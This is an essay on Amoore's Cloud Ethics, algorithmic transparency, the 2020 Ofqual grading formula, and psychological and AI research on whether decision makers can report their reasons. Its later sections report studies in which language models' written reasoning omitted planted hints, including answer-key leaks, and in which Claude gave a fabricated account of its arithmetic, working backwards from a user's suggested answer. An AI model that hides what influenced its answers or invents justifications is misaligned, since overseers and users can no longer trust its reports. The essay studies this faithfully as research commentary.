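In *Doubtful Algorithms*, Amoore gives three examples of limits she wants people to listen for. Nobody can fully clean a dataset, and the errors that remain affect the calculation. A face-matching system fails in 14% of cases because the light is outside the range it can handle. A pattern-recognition system's standard of what is normal depends on its training examples. Amoore writes these in the first person, as if the data and the software were speaking, but they are facts that engineers can discover and report.

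They are also more ordinary than the theory around them. By 2019 computer scientists including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru had proposed "model cards" and "datasheets", short documents that describe a model's purpose, its training data and how its error rate varies between groups and conditions. A border agency that published the 14% figure would be doing roughly what Pasquale wants. Publishing it would also help the agency's officers, who could move a passenger into better light.

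Amoore wants a partial account to include more than a datasheet does. She borrows an idea from the novelist John Fowles, who was aware as he wrote of other directions the story could have taken. Designers make similar choices when they set a parameter or discard a cluster, and she wants people to be able to reopen those choices. In a conversation with the legal scholar Fleur Johns, Amoore gave an example from the pandemic. When Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's former chief adviser, gave evidence to MPs in 2021, they saw a picture of a planning whiteboard that included the question "who do we not save?" Amoore sees this as a kind of parameter, a setting that somebody could have chosen differently.

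That alternative was worth recovering, but MPs could discuss it only because somebody had kept the picture and released it. People recover rejected alternatives from minutes, drafts, old models and test results. An institution that is allowed to keep all of these secret does not have to give even a partial account, so Amoore's proposal depends on a good deal of ordinary transparency.

Amoore also treats breakdowns as accounts of how a system works. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, was producing white supremacist messages within a day. Most commentators called this an aberration, but Amoore argues that Microsoft had designed Tay to produce things nobody had anticipated, so the episode showed how it normally worked. This is good advice for investigators, who should respond to a serious failure by also asking what the system was doing when nobody complained.

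### The unattributable

A scoring system describes people by their attributes and weights each attribute based on what happened to other people who had it. Amoore calls what this leaves out "the unattributable", which includes anything a person might do or claim that no past record contains. She wants people to "amplify" it by refusing to let inferences from other people's data decide someone's future.

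Amoore admits that one person can do little about this alone. She once embarrassed her son by objecting to facial recognition at a supermarket till. Deleting the image of her face would not have satisfied her, because she expected the system to use it to adjust its matching, which would affect other customers.

The unattributable gives an official little help in deciding a case. An asylum caseworker has to grant or refuse each claim on the basis of some attribute of the claimant, such as her membership of a persecuted group. Her unrealised potential does not distinguish her from other claimants. The idea makes more sense as a limit on which decisions may rest on predictions from data about other people. Criminal courts already observe one such limit, since they may not convict a man merely because most people with his record are guilty.

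Somebody also has to voice the doubts that a score leaves out, and Amoore turns here to *parrhesia*, or risky speech, which Foucault discussed in his last lectures. The speaker is committed to the truth of what she says, puts herself in danger by saying it and cannot know what will follow. Amoore's example is Feynman's separate appendix to the *Challenger* report. But Feynman, as a Nobel laureate, risked rather little. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who told the commission about the warnings before the launch, was shunned at work and left the company.

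*For cloud ethics* applies the idea to a hiring tool that Amazon developed from 2014 and later abandoned because it marked down women's applications. It suggests that managers and scientists should keep documenting the failures of such tools, preferably in public. The developers who doubted Amazon's tool stayed anonymous even after the story came out, which suggests that they expected to be punished for speaking. An ethics that relies on people speaking at their own risk needs rules to protect them, and those would be familiar accountability rules.

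### Does anyone need a complete account?

Transparency might still work even if Butler, Haraway, Foucault and Derrida are all right that nobody can give a complete account of anything, because hardly anyone who asks for transparency wants a complete account. A loan applicant wants to know which facts counted against her, whether they were correct and whether the lender was entitled to use them. A judge sentencing a burglar may mention the planning, the previous convictions and the guilty plea, and an appeal court can review those reasons without knowing how the judge's childhood affected her feelings about property. Accountability seems to need adequate reasons, and Amoore's premises do not show that these are impossible to give.

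The comparison between people and machines also uses "opacity" for two different conditions. A person's account has gaps because she cannot remember or observe much of what formed her, whereas a network's weights are all on record but hard to interpret. An analyst can change one input and rerun the network a thousand times, which nobody can do with a border officer. But the officer can offer a reason she is prepared to stand by, and change her mind if someone shows her it is a bad one.

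Amoore could reply that the institution will usually be the one to decide which reasons are adequate. A lender may think it enough to tell an applicant that her score was above the threshold. I find this the most persuasive defence of Amoore's position, since a fixed standard can exclude complaints that nobody has thought of yet. But the applicant can challenge the lender's standard by showing what it leaves out, such as the data behind the score. If her only complaint were that the reasons were incomplete, she could make it against any decision, including one to approve her loan.

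Guha asks how a court can treat a convict as a unified site of punishment or pardon if responsibility for an algorithm's actions has no unified location. He leaves the question open, but it is also an objection to the argument, because courts hold people responsible without knowing everything that made them act, and few of us think they should stop.

In her reply to a forum on the book, Amoore distinguishes being accountable from giving an account. Algorithms cannot be accountable, she says, because that would require the clear-sighted account that advocates of explainable AI hope for. People can still call on algorithms to give partial accounts of the conditions that produced them. (The publisher's description of Amoore's book nonetheless calls cloud ethics an approach to holding algorithms accountable.)

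A simpler reason an algorithm can't be accountable is that it cannot pay compensation, lose its job or promise to do better. People and organisations can do all of these, often without giving a clear-sighted account of what they did. A border agency can compensate a traveller whom its software wrongly flagged even if nobody finds out why. The philosopher Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* that public debate has focused too narrowly on algorithms and their opacity, and that accountability is a social practice. Amoore seems to accept the narrow picture of accountability and to reject accountability because of it.

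### What her reviewers asked

Several of the geographers in the forum, published in the *AAG Review of Books* in 2021, raised related worries. Emily Gilbert asked whether attending to opacity and partiality avoids holding anyone to account for what algorithms do. She also found it unclear how Amoore would address racial bias, and doubted that recognising the complexity of algorithms would disrupt military investment in them, since their unpredictable potential is partly why armed forces want them.

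Amoore agrees that it is fundamental to ask who is responsible for harm. She argues that partial accounts multiply the places where people can raise ethical questions, and that naming a single culprit may hide the others. Her example is the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, an American military programme for recognising objects in drone footage. In her view the protest was necessary, but because it drew a line between war and commerce, it did not challenge Dex-Net, a project funded by both Google and the US Department of Defense that helps robots recognise and grasp objects. On race, she argues that past police violence leaves a residue in recognition algorithms that talk of "bias" does not capture. She concedes that she has only begun to work out the implications.

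This does not answer Gilbert, because having more places to intervene does not settle who must act when border officers wrongly detain a Black traveller. It may even help the agency, the contractor and the officer avoid responsibility, since each can blame the others.

Pip Thornton objected that an ethics of algorithms has to deal with the companies that own and profit from them. She wrote that if the author is absent, capital has filled the space. Amoore accepts that she does not treat technology companies as the main site of accountability, because she thinks the problem is more serious than their power. When Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software in 2020, she says, the first question should have been which other ways of recognising people would spread behind this appearance of accountability. Her warning is fair, since police forces can buy software elsewhere. But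 the suspension stopped a very large supplier from selling them one product, and it came after years of campaigning aimed at Amazon.

Till Straube asked Amoore whether her frequent use of words with several meanings was a style of writing or a deliberate way of investigating. Amoore replied that she looks for moments that unsettle her. One came when she heard border-software designers use "bias" approvingly, for the way a model gives some signals more weight than others. Every model has to do this, so she concludes that an unbiased algorithm is impossible.

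The conclusion shows the risk Straube had in mind. A model has to weight signals unequally, but campaigners who complain of bias usually mean something else, for example that a system produces twice as many false alarms for one ethnic group as for another. A model does not have to produce that disparity, and an auditor can measure whether it does.

Straube also asked what body Amoore meant when she wrote that doubt is "felt, lived, and sensed" as an algorithm learns. Amoore's reply is about the people who live with the decisions and the strain this puts on them. The word "embodied" fits those people better than it fits an algorithm, but the reply doesn't explain her claim about algorithms.

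Nathaniel O'Grady suggested that people can live with doubt in different ways, which may lead to different responses. He could have taken this point further. NASA's managers used doubt about the evidence to justify launching *Challenger*. Tobacco companies spent decades encouraging doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Amoore needs some way to distinguish doubts that deserve attention from doubts that serve as excuses, and people usually do this by looking at the evidence.

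Amoore's verdicts on actual policies are milder than her theory. Helsinki and Amsterdam set up AI registers, public lists of the algorithms the cities use. She calls such steps important but insufficient, and compares them with human rights, which Derrida thought we need even though they always fall short. She says much the same about the legal challenge to the Home Office's visa algorithm. If this is her considered view, cloud ethics supplements transparency rather than replacing it. Pasquale could agree that people should keep asking questions after a city publishes its register.

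Other reviewers disagree about whether the lack of practical advice is a fault. Jeffery (2021), in *Louise Amoore, Cloud Ethics*, counts it among the book's greatest merits because it makes readers engage with the difficulty themselves. The sympathetic *For cloud ethics* admits that its approach leaves "nothing clear regarding organizational practice". In *Society and Space*, McElroy contrasts the book with the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, who organised to stop their landlord from installing facial recognition. Knowing who wanted the cameras and who could cancel them was enough for the tenants to act.

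### England's A-level grades in 2020

Amoore's own favourite example of cloud ethics in public life is a protest by teenagers. A-levels are the exams that English students take at 18, and universities use the results to decide whom to admit. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel the 2020 exams, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers for two things. One was the grade each student would most likely have achieved, and the other was a ranking of the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual then ignored the teachers' grades and calculated the share of the class that should receive each grade:

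share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years. The share predicted from this year's class's GCSE results, from exams taken at 16, is q, and the share predicted from the earlier students' GCSE results is p. The fraction of this year's class with GCSE records is r. The formula starts from the school's past results and adjusts them if this year's class was stronger or weaker at 16. Students then received the available grades in order of rank.

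In a made-up class of 20, every student has GCSE records. In recent years, 10% of the school's students in this subject got an A and nobody got an A*, the top grade. GCSE results predict As for 20% of this year's class and 15% of the earlier students, and A*s for 4% of each group. The share of As is then 10 + (20 − 15) = 15%, or three students, and the share of A*s is 0 + (4 − 4) = 0%. The top-ranked student therefore gets an A, even if she is the best in the country.

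UnHerd (2020) reported that around 40% of grades came out below the teachers' predictions. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be generous, and slightly larger ones got a mixture of these and calculated grades. This favoured private schools, which have more small classes. Their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. Students demonstrated, some with placards that read "Fuck the algorithm". On 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government replaced the calculated grades with teachers' assessments. Meadway (2020), in *‘Fuck the Algorithm’*, called this a major victory for the protesters.

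Opacity was not the main problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) points out that Ofqual had consulted the public in April, received about 12,000 replies and reported how many people disagreed with its proposals. A committee of MPs examined the broad plan in July and identified problems. In August Ofqual explained its final method in about 300 pages. But the committee had not seen the actual model, so outsiders could examine the details only once students had their grades.

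Amoore acknowledges that this was an old-fashioned algorithm that followed written rules and used no machine learning, and that teachers and computer scientists could partly trace how it worked. She is interested in the students' response. As she saw it, they objected that someone had made their potential calculable from other people's past performance, and did not ask for a fairer version. She calls this a moment when cloud ethics "broke the surface". She also notes that such systems had harmed many groups for years without causing the same shock.

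The case does support her claim that bias is not the only possible harm. Suppose Ofqual had corrected the formula so that private and state schools did equally well. The student at the top of the made-up class would still have lost an A* because of people who left the school before her. She would have had a reasonable complaint that neither a fairer average nor a clearer explanation would have resolved.

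But the students rejected a prediction that let a school's record override a teacher's judgement of the individual, not prediction as such. The grades they demanded, and got, were predictions too, since Ofqual had asked teachers what each student would probably have achieved in the exam. Many also objected to the unfairness between schools, which Amoore plays down. Chaddah (2020), in *The Exam Result Algorithm Didn’t Treat Young People With Contempt*, blamed the government and the class system, and wrote that the algorithm had merely perpetuated the problem. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. Chaddah's article answers this well, because ministers had wanted to limit grade inflation and the formula did that.

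The case also gives Pasquale some support. Once the method was public, people who understood statistics could explain why small classes had done so well, and journalists and students could use their findings. Kolkman (2020), in *F**k the algorithm?*, calls this the emergence of a "critical audience" and thinks it a more effective remedy for bias than making algorithms more explainable. Kemper and Kolkman had already argued in *Transparent to whom?* that accountability requires such an audience. Hundreds of thousands of students received their grades on the same day and could compare them. People whom a visa office refuses one at a time would need an auditor or a court to compare their cases for them.

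### Practical limits and alien concepts

One can doubt transparency without relying on Butler or Derrida. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency, most of them practical. Disclosure may, for example, come too late, reach people who have no power to act on it, or bury them in detail. It can also lead people to believe that seeing inside a system means understanding it. The A-level grades illustrate the problem of timing, since publishing the formula in May might have prevented the protests. This seems to me a better basis for criticising transparency than Amoore's because, unlike the impossibility of a complete account, each limit suggests a repair, such as earlier publication or an auditor with the power to stop a system.

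In *Beyond Human* (2021), the media theorist M. Beatrice Fazi goes further than Amoore. She argues that deep learning forms abstractions that are incommensurable with human concepts, meaning that there is no common measure for translating between them. An explanation in human terms would then not even partly capture what the network does, because nothing in human thought would correspond to it. Amoore puts people and algorithms in the same predicament, whereas Fazi thinks they differ in kind. If Fazi is right, Butler's account of human opacity is a poor guide to machines.

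Her claim looks too strong given recent interpretability research. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Claude's Texas features for California ones, its answer changed as they had predicted, so at least one step in that calculation corresponded closely enough to a human concept for researchers to name it. Much of what these networks do may still resist translation, but researchers can investigate how much does, case by case, and neither Fazi's argument nor Amoore's can settle that in advance.

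Interest in *Cloud Ethics* has continued since chatbots became common. In *Political Geography*, Elke Schwarz observed that the book's questions had become more pressing since its publication, and Fazi praised its treatment of partial accounts. Amoore now directs the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham. Her *Machine learning political orders* moves from what a single algorithm can reveal to how governments fit political problems to a model's target. Ofqual's formula did something similar without machine learning. It kept national results close to those of earlier years and made no allowance for an exceptional student at an ordinary school.

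## Do people and language models know why they decide as they do?

Amoore takes from Judith Butler the idea that people, like algorithms, are partly opaque to themselves. Butler's reasons are philosophical, but psychologists have tested a narrower version of the claim. They introduce something that influences people's choices, ask those people why they chose as they did, and check whether their answers mention the influence. Researchers now run much the same test on language models.

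### Choosing between identical stockings

The best-known experiments on people are in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of them, interviewers posing as market researchers laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

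In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Learning that pair made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight target words, learning the relevant pair raised the average share of students who gave the target from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never cited them as reasons for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

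Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain their judgements by picking a plausible cause, using the same general ideas about behaviour they would apply to anyone else. Such an explanation can still be right if the real cause is noticeable and is the kind of thing people expect to matter.

The best evidence for this theory is that people also report influences that had no effect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without it predicted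 almost the same effect. If an outsider can supply the same explanation, the people giving it probably did not find it by looking inward.

These experiments do not show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected mistakes, though they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Most of their evidence also concerns groups. If a word pair raises the share of students who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who say it would have said it anyway, and a student who says he named Tide because his mother buys it may be right.

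Critics soon also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed one of Nisbett's later studies and found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. They recommended asking when people have such access rather than whether they have it at all.

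### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving a false explanation for a choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it.

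Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 such rounds, or 13%. The total rises to no more than 26% when it includes everyone who mentioned a switch in an interview afterwards. Switches between similar-looking faces were no harder to notice than switches between dissimilar ones, and even when participants had unlimited time and the faces were very different, they immediately noticed at most 27% of switches. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

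Independent raters found the explanations for switched photographs just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been why they chose the original. Others described the face they had originally picked, so participants sometimes still gave their real reason. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards counted against the possibility that participants had noticed the switch and been too polite to say so.

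*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's much-cited article had never produced. Researchers at the same laboratory later had people choose between two jams or two teas, then switched the samples. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the switch was from cinnamon-apple jam to bitter grapefruit.

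Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give a detailed, confident explanation that is false without knowing it. It does not show that most explanations are false, because people seldom have to defend a choice that somebody has secretly reversed. A loan officer also differs from someone judging strangers' faces because she can reread the file she worked from before she answers.

### Planting hints for language models

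Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit things that influenced the answer. In a 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without and then with a planted hint, such as a snippet of grading code that revealed an answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

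Training models to get the right answer improved these figures modestly, then stopped helping. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that rewarded them for exploiting a hint. The models used the hints, but in most settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the six kinds were text, and together they changed 10,276 answers to the one the hint suggested.

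| What the hint told the model | Answers it shifted | Share whose reasoning acknowledged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

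The overall rate was 69.7%, much higher than in the Anthropic study, but it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his test counted more kinds of acknowledgement.

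The rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Those in the table come from another language model, which classified the reasoning by whether it relied on the hint. A second method, which mostly searched for telltale phrases, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion, compared with 53.9% in the table. A model may well write that a professor favours B and then give an argument for B that looks independent, which the two methods would classify differently.

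Some of the answers may also have changed by chance. The sixth hint just moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, and 186 answers shifted. If as many of the 650 answers in the first row changed by chance, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the rate for the rest could be about 50%. So Young's figures are better evidence that models differ in faithfulness than of how faithful any one model is.

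People who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whatever that reasoning contains. The gap still matters to a benefits claimant who sees only the answer.

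These results don't show that the models have more insight into their decisions than the shoppers had, because the hints were stated in the prompt, whereas nobody had told the shoppers that the right-hand pair was the best. A fairer comparison would use influences that nobody has spelled out. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) comes closer, because it looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign of such reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length before answering did better than others on this test, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

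Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a model's written reasoning can help people catch dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't exactly match the model's internal process. A reader learns much more from finding a planned fraud in the text than from finding nothing suspicious.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments compare a model's words with its behaviour. For one simple task, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's words with what happened inside it, using the circuit tracing they also applied to the Dallas question. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. One pathway inside the model estimated that the total was near 92, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95.

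When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign of it when they traced the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It developed its internal shortcuts in training because they produced correct totals, but it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written.

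Claude is not the only model that adds in a strange way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much like turning the hands of a clock.

This closely parallels Nisbett and Wilson's findings, because the explanation comes from common knowledge about how people do arithmetic. The explanation also justifies the answer, since anyone who carries the 1 will get 95, but carrying the 1 isn't what produced the answer.

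In a more troubling example, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, which it could not do directly. The user said they had got 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. A reader would have seen what looked like an independent calculation confirming the user's result. When the model had to take the square root of 0.64 instead, its written working matched how it had reached the result, and changing the user's suggestion did not change that result. The same model can therefore give true and false accounts of its calculations in the same style.

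### Can a model report what is happening inside it?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that language models' reports about themselves are not always just imitations of human explanations, so they can have some value as evidence. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept, then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he knew what he had inserted, he could check the answer.

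Models sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at this, succeeded only about 20% of the time even at the best settings, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". But false alarms are rare. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. They trace the ability mainly to the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In another experiment, researchers used the prompt to give a model accurate information about how such introspection might work, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.2%.

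In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models. The models could detect that a concept had been injected even when they could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete things such as "apple". They had real access to their internal states but also confabulated, which makes their reports harder both to dismiss and to rely on.

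None of this yet helps a rejected applicant. Detecting an inserted concept is very different from identifying which of several hundred facts in a file led to a refusal, and nobody has shown that models can reliably report those facts.

### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and three colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means explaining what something does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. A loan officer explains a refusal this way when she says she thought the applicant was unlikely to repay, and nobody expects her to describe what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and his colleagues think that decision software should likewise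 give reasons for its decisions, and that explanations of its internal architecture would often be less useful.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore, that concern is mistaken.

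Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, and their argument counts mainly against premise 2. They think important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible without unreasonable burden. Engineers can inspect and redesign algorithms much more easily than anyone can brains, so more transparency is feasible for algorithms. This seems right. If a lender can easily record which facts changed each score, it should do so even if its loan officers can't retrace their own reasoning.

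Their main example is the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An explanation in terms of beliefs and aims would say that the flight-control software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation omits the facts investigators most needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor and that the sensor had failed.

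The example shows that reasons are not always enough, but it is weaker evidence for treating machines differently from people. Investigators who blame a crash on a pilot also look beyond the pilot's reasons, at fatigue, training and the layout of the cockpit. In a later paper on when the intentional stance is sufficient, Zerilli accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no reasons to report. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value divided by the cube of another's. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs. By contrast, when a loan officer mentions an unstable income, the applicant knows roughly what she means and what evidence would count against it. Language models make this difference harder to see because they explain themselves in ordinary words,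 but those words can describe a procedure the model did not use, as in the example of adding 36 and 59.

### Reasons that people have to live up to

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes premise 1. He accepts that people often misreport the causes of their decisions. But a person who gives a reason usually commits herself to acting on it. A recruiter who says she rejected a man because he lacked experience will face criticism if she then hires someone with no more experience, so she has an incentive to make her later decisions fit her stated reason. Software that produces post hoc explanations has no such effect on the model. If it attributes a prediction of reoffending to age when the model used ethnicity, the model will keep using ethnicity until a person intervenes.

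Later choice-blindness experiments give this some support. People who had defended a face they had not chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair later. Strandberg and colleagues misled participants about which side of a political question they had taken. Many then defended the opposite view, and their attitudes were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

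This evidence shows that explanations can make people more consistent, but the participants had become committed to something the experimenters had made up. An official who rejects a woman out of prejudice and attributes the decision to her lack of experience may well apply the experience rule more strictly from then on. That makes the official's decisions easier to predict, but it doesn't tell the woman why she was turned down.

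Peters also argues that people must usually be right about their reasons, because otherwise others would criticise them for inconsistency far more often. But inconsistency can be hard to see. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which people were less likely to help someone in distress if other witnesses were present, but firmly denied that the witnesses had affected them. Someone watching a single emergency could not have shown that any one person's denial was false.

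Reasoning models also complicate the contrast, because what a model writes early in a conversation affects what it writes next, so its stated reasons can shape its answer. Young's models sometimes changed their answers to match ones they had supposedly given before. But a new conversation normally starts without the old one, and nothing ensures that the model will apply the reason it gave one applicant to the next. The lender can make that commitment itself by testing whether the model follows the stated rule and withdrawing the model if it doesn't.

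A loan officer can lose her job for lying about a refusal, which gives her a reason to check the file before she explains it. But the threat may also encourage her to choose whichever explanation sounds safest, and it cannot help her report an influence she never noticed. With a language model, any incentive to check the explanations has to apply to the people who deploy it.

A lawyer can check an officer's explanation against her notes, her colleagues' accounts and her earlier decisions, while asking a language model to explain itself again may only produce another plausible paragraph. But an analyst can rerun the model on the same file with one fact changed to see whether its decision changes, whereas Nisbett and Wilson needed dozens of shoppers to detect that an item's position affected their choices, and still could not tell which shoppers it had influenced.

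The strongest reason to demand more of machines is their scale. A quirk in a widely used model can affect everyone it scores, while an officer's quirk affects only the people she sees. The psychological evidence is a good reason to distrust explanations from both people and models until someone has checked them, but checking a model usually costs far less per decision because it makes so many. A £50,000 audit costs 5p per decision for a model that scores a million applicants, and £50 per decision for an officer who sees a thousand.

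## Can it be responsible to rely on an output one cannot explain?

A lender that distrusts every available explanation of its model can still measure how often the model is right. Philosophers disagree about how far such a record justifies believing the model's next score. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer has no idea how it works. Their opponents hold that the believer must also have access to reasons.

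Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if a reliable machine made it, but not if a bad machine made it by luck. The best-known counterexample to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant, Norman. His clairvoyance is reliable, but he has no evidence that he has this power or that anyone could. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Under simple reliabilism, his belief is justified, yet most people think he should not hold it.

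Norman doesn't know how his clairvoyance works and has no evidence that it works at all. Suppose he had written down 500 beliefs it gave him, and newspapers had confirmed 480 of them. He still couldn't explain his power, but relying on it would no longer seem foolish. People can have good reasons to trust a source without knowing how it works, and much of the argument about opaque models is over whether such reasons are enough.

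### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations, which run through far more steps than anyone can check. If a belief about a result comes from a reliable simulation, the researcher is justified in holding it without surveying those steps. Unlike Goldman, they add that a researcher who relies on a method for showing that a simulation is reliable must be able to defend that method. They list four sources of evidence:

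- Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree. Epidemiologists, for example, compared a simulation of individual Italians with one that divides the world into a grid of local populations, starting both from the same conditions.
- A history of successes and failures shows which programming methods have worked before.
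- Expert knowledge also counts, but Durán and Formanek regard it as weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

This deals with the Norman case by partly agreeing with reliabilism's opponents. The researcher does need reasons, but they concern how well the simulation performs, not how it reached a particular result.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine. Their example is an imaginary system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that if dose-AI is reliable, hospital staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right without knowing how the system arrived at it. They doubt that explanation methods can do better, because a program that explains dose-AI is itself opaque, and staff would need grounds for trusting that program too.

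This is a fair objection to a method like LIME. It does not apply to a readable scoring system, which needs no separate explainer, or to a counterfactual explanation, which anyone able to run the model can check. Evidence of reliability also leads to a regress, because somebody has to vouch for the validation study, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the regress ends.

Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two doctors both accept the prediction and put safety first, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

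Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that Durán and Jongsma say in one place that trustworthy results do not require transparency and in another that it is necessary. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that one of the commentators' main worries concerned the merits of their theory as an alternative to transparency. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, again presents reliability as an alternative that does not depend on seeing inside the algorithm. It seems more sensible to treat looking inside the algorithm as one more source of evidence about reliability, which may be valuable or worthless depending on the case.

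Some philosophers think that trusting a system, unlike relying on it, takes an "extra factor" beyond reliability. Durán and a co-author review this debate. A loan officer doesn't have to settle it, because she only needs to know whether she may rely on the score.

### The comparison with aspirin

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Well-explained treatments have also harmed people. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as they could from women with cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where knowledge of causes is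 incomplete, careful testing protects patients better than explanation does, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand may lead to deaths.

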